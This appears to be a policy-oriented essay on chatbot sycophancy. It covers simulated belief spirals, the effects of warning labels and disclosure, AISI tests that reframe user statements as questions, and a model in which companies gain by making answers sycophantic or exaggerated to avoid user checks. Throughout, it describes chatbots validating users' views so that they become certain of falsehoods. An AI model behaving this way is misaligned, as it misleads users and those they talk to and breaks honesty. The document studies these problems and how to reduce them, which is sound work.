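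The attorneys general asked that users be notified after exposure, which amounts to a late warning. The delay would not matter to an ideal reasoner, who can reconsider everything she has heard. If she was 99.97 percent sure of her view after 20 agreements and then learned what a warned user knows, her confidence would fall to 60 percent. Real people may find it much harder to revise their beliefs this way. Torres and Brooks both became suspicious late and kept spiraling.

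### When disclosing a bias backfires

Regulators have long relied on disclosure to protect people from biased human advisers. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this approach by asking participants to estimate the value of jars of coins they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Each participant received advice from someone who had examined the jars closely. Some advisers were paid more if the participant's estimate was accurate, and others if it was high.

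Advisers who gained from high estimates gave inflated advice, and they inflated it further when the researchers told participants about this incentive. Participants discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off. The researchers suggested that advisers exaggerated more because they expected participants to discount the advice, and because they felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

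Later studies found both harms and benefits from disclosure. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, people could trust the adviser less yet feel more pressure to follow the advice. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

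Users of a labelled chatbot could also discount its advice too little. But disclosure backfired in the coin experiment because the advisers reacted to it, and the simulated chatbot does not react to a warning.

But the company behind a real chatbot might put less effort into reducing sycophancy once a label was in place, as the advisers did when they felt that disclosure excused them. Or it might reduce sycophancy to avoid publishing an embarrassing figure, much as advisers avoided conflicts they would have had to disclose. A published rate seems more likely than a general warning to have this second effect, because every company could display the same warning no matter how sycophantic its chatbot was.

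### Small rates and a billion users

Chandra and colleagues point out that a tiny rate among a billion users is still many people, so a low rate alone is not a good reason to dismiss a risk. But we can't use the simulated rates to estimate how many people are at risk, because they apply only to users who spend 100 rounds on a question they are undecided about.

Estimating the number of cases requires knowing how many people have such a conversation. If one user in 10,000 does, that is 100,000 people out of a billion. At the highest simulated rate for warned users, about 1.5 percent, there would be at most about 1,500 cases. Some of these would have happened with an impartial chatbot too.

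Other assumptions give very different answers. If the same 100,000 people began with only 10 percent confidence in the falsehood, a warned user's average risk would be at most 0.11 percent, or about 110 cases. If they were undecided and unwarned, and π were 0.5, the rate would be 31 percent, or 31,000 cases. Nobody knows which of these assumptions is closest to reality, or how many people have such conversations. The simulations are therefore better evidence of which conditions raise the rate of false certainty than of how many people are affected.

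The scale argument also supports warnings. A label that protected 0.1 percent of a billion users would help a million people, even though an experiment with a few thousand participants would probably be too small to detect the effect.

### The case for and against relying on warnings

Companies can add warnings cheaply, without retraining a model. In the simulations, a warning at π = 0.5 cuts the rate of catastrophic spirals from 31 percent to at most about 1.5 percent. Retraining the chatbot to lower π from 0.5 to 0.1 would still leave unwarned users with a rate of about 3 percent.

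This comparison assumes that every user understands the warning and applies it perfectly. If the warning worked fully for some users and not at all for the others, it would have to work for more than nine in ten to match the retrained chatbot. The banners that Ibrahim and colleagues tested were far less effective than that. Retraining also protects people who ignore labels, don't understand them or have stopped noticing them.

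An ineffective warning could do harm if it reassures people. Users may believe they have corrected for sycophancy, and regulators may believe they have dealt with it, so the label could stay in use for years even if both are wrong.

A warning can also shift blame to the user, since a company can point out that it told her not to trust the chatbot's agreement. Chandra and colleagues' first recommendation is that developers and policymakers should not attribute delusional spirals to lazy or irrational thinking, or to a lack of vigilance.

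A warning label does not necessarily release a company from its other legal duties. The attorneys general list the duty to warn users separately from the duty not to market defective products, so a warning would not automatically satisfy the latter. SB 243 also states that its requirements do not relieve operators of duties under other laws.

Warnings may also do little to protect the people users talk to afterwards. Konigsberg extended the simulation so that, after talking to the chatbot, the user discusses the question with a listener who assumes she is an ordinary honest source, and measured how far the listener's final belief differed from what it would have been if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. Warned users almost never became certain of the falsehood, but their effect on listeners was 85 to 95 percent as large as that of unwarned users.

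Konigsberg attributes the effect to listeners not challenging a warned user's mild bias because it sounds reasonable. But the measure also counts truths that the listener never hears. A warned user who has learned nothing from a highly sycophantic chatbot has much less truth to pass on than a user of an impartial chatbot. Much of the effect may therefore come from missing knowledge rather than the spread of false beliefs. Either way, a better chatbot would help the listener more than a label that only the user sees.

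### Making chatbots less sycophantic

Chandra and colleagues also recommend addressing sycophancy directly, because preventing chatbots from inventing facts is not enough. They advise against expecting awareness campaigns to eliminate the problem, though such campaigns should reduce it. The model clearly supports reducing sycophancy for unwarned users, because any cut in the sycophancy rate (π) makes catastrophic spirals rarer.

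If a company reduced π from 0.9 to 0.5, warned users would become certain of a falsehood slightly more often, because a moderately sycophantic chatbot is more believable than an extremely sycophantic one. But their typical confidence in the truth after 100 rounds would also rise from about 60 percent to about 94 percent. A regulator who looked only at the rate of false certainty would wrongly conclude that the improved chatbot was worse for warned users.

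There are signs that training can reduce sycophancy. In *Ask Don't Tell*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-4o notably more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute suggests that developers may have trained the newer models to avoid sycophancy, but it did not test this explanation.

The institute mainly studied how a user's wording affects the reply. Its researchers wrote yes-or-no questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then turned each into statements on the same subject. Two other language models scored the replies for sycophancy. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy also increased with the certainty the user expressed, from plain statements to "I believe" to "I am convinced".

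The last result suggests that the feedback loop could be stronger than in the simulations, where π stays the same however confident the user becomes. If a real chatbot becomes more sycophantic as its user becomes more confident, a false belief would get harder to correct as it gets stronger.

The difference between questions and statements suggests a simple defence. A neutral question gives the chatbot no opinion to validate. If we assume that the simulated chatbot would always answer such questions impartially, then:

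effective sycophancy rate = π × share of rounds in which the user states a view

At π = 0.5, an unwarned user who asked neutral questions in at least two out of three rounds would have no tipping point.

Developers can also have a model automatically turn a user's statements into questions before answering them. AISI tested this in a single step and with a second model doing the rewriting. Both methods reduced sycophancy and worked much better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. They could also protect users who have never heard of the problem, since the user doesn't have to do anything.

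These tests used single messages written for the experiment, on topics without a clear correct answer. In a long conversation, a user may have already revealed what she believes before she asks a neutral question, and turning her latest message into a question would not remove those earlier messages. AISI lists longer conversations as a subject for future work.

### How checking habits can reward sycophancy

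Better training methods will help only if companies want to use them. In Cheng and Reshidi's model, a company that wants its chatbot to look as reliable as advertised can gain from sycophancy, depending on how users check its answers. This happens because the chatbot is less reliable on some topics and the user does not know which.

A highly reliable chatbot has strong evidence, so its answers often differ sharply from what the user expected, while a less reliable chatbot's honest answers stay closer to her expectations because its evidence is weaker. If the user checks all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the weaker chatbot's answers so that it looks as confident as the advertised one.

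The incentive can reverse if a user mainly checks answers that surprise her. The weaker chatbot's answers tend to be further from the truth, so each check is likely to hurt its reputation. It can make a check less likely by moving its answer towards what she already believes.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the chatbot's honest answer is 2 units away from the user's belief. She checks it 40 percent of the time, and a check reveals an average squared error of 1, so the expected damage to the company's reputation is 0.4 × 1, or 0.4. If the chatbot instead gives an answer only 1.5 units away, the average squared error rises to 1.25, but she checks it only 30 percent of the time. The expected damage falls to 0.3 × 1.25, or 0.375, so the less honest answer is better for the company.

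In one of Cheng and Reshidi's calculations, users almost never check answers that match their beliefs and check very surprising ones about a quarter of the time. The company's best policy is then to make about 85 percent of answers sycophantic. If users instead check a quarter of all answers, regardless of how surprising they are, the best policy is to exaggerate every answer by about 19 percent.

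So removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove every reason for sycophancy. A sycophancy warning might help in a way that Chandra and colleagues could not show with their simulations. If it persuaded users to check welcome answers as often as surprising ones, companies would gain less from sycophancy. But they would gain from exaggeration instead, and Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes complete honesty a company's best policy.

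Cheng and Reshidi's result depends on users not knowing how reliable the chatbot is on a given topic. Independent tests published topic by topic would reduce that uncertainty and so weaken the company's reason to distort answers in either direction. Cheng and Reshidi did not analyse such tests or show that any real company reasons as their model assumes.
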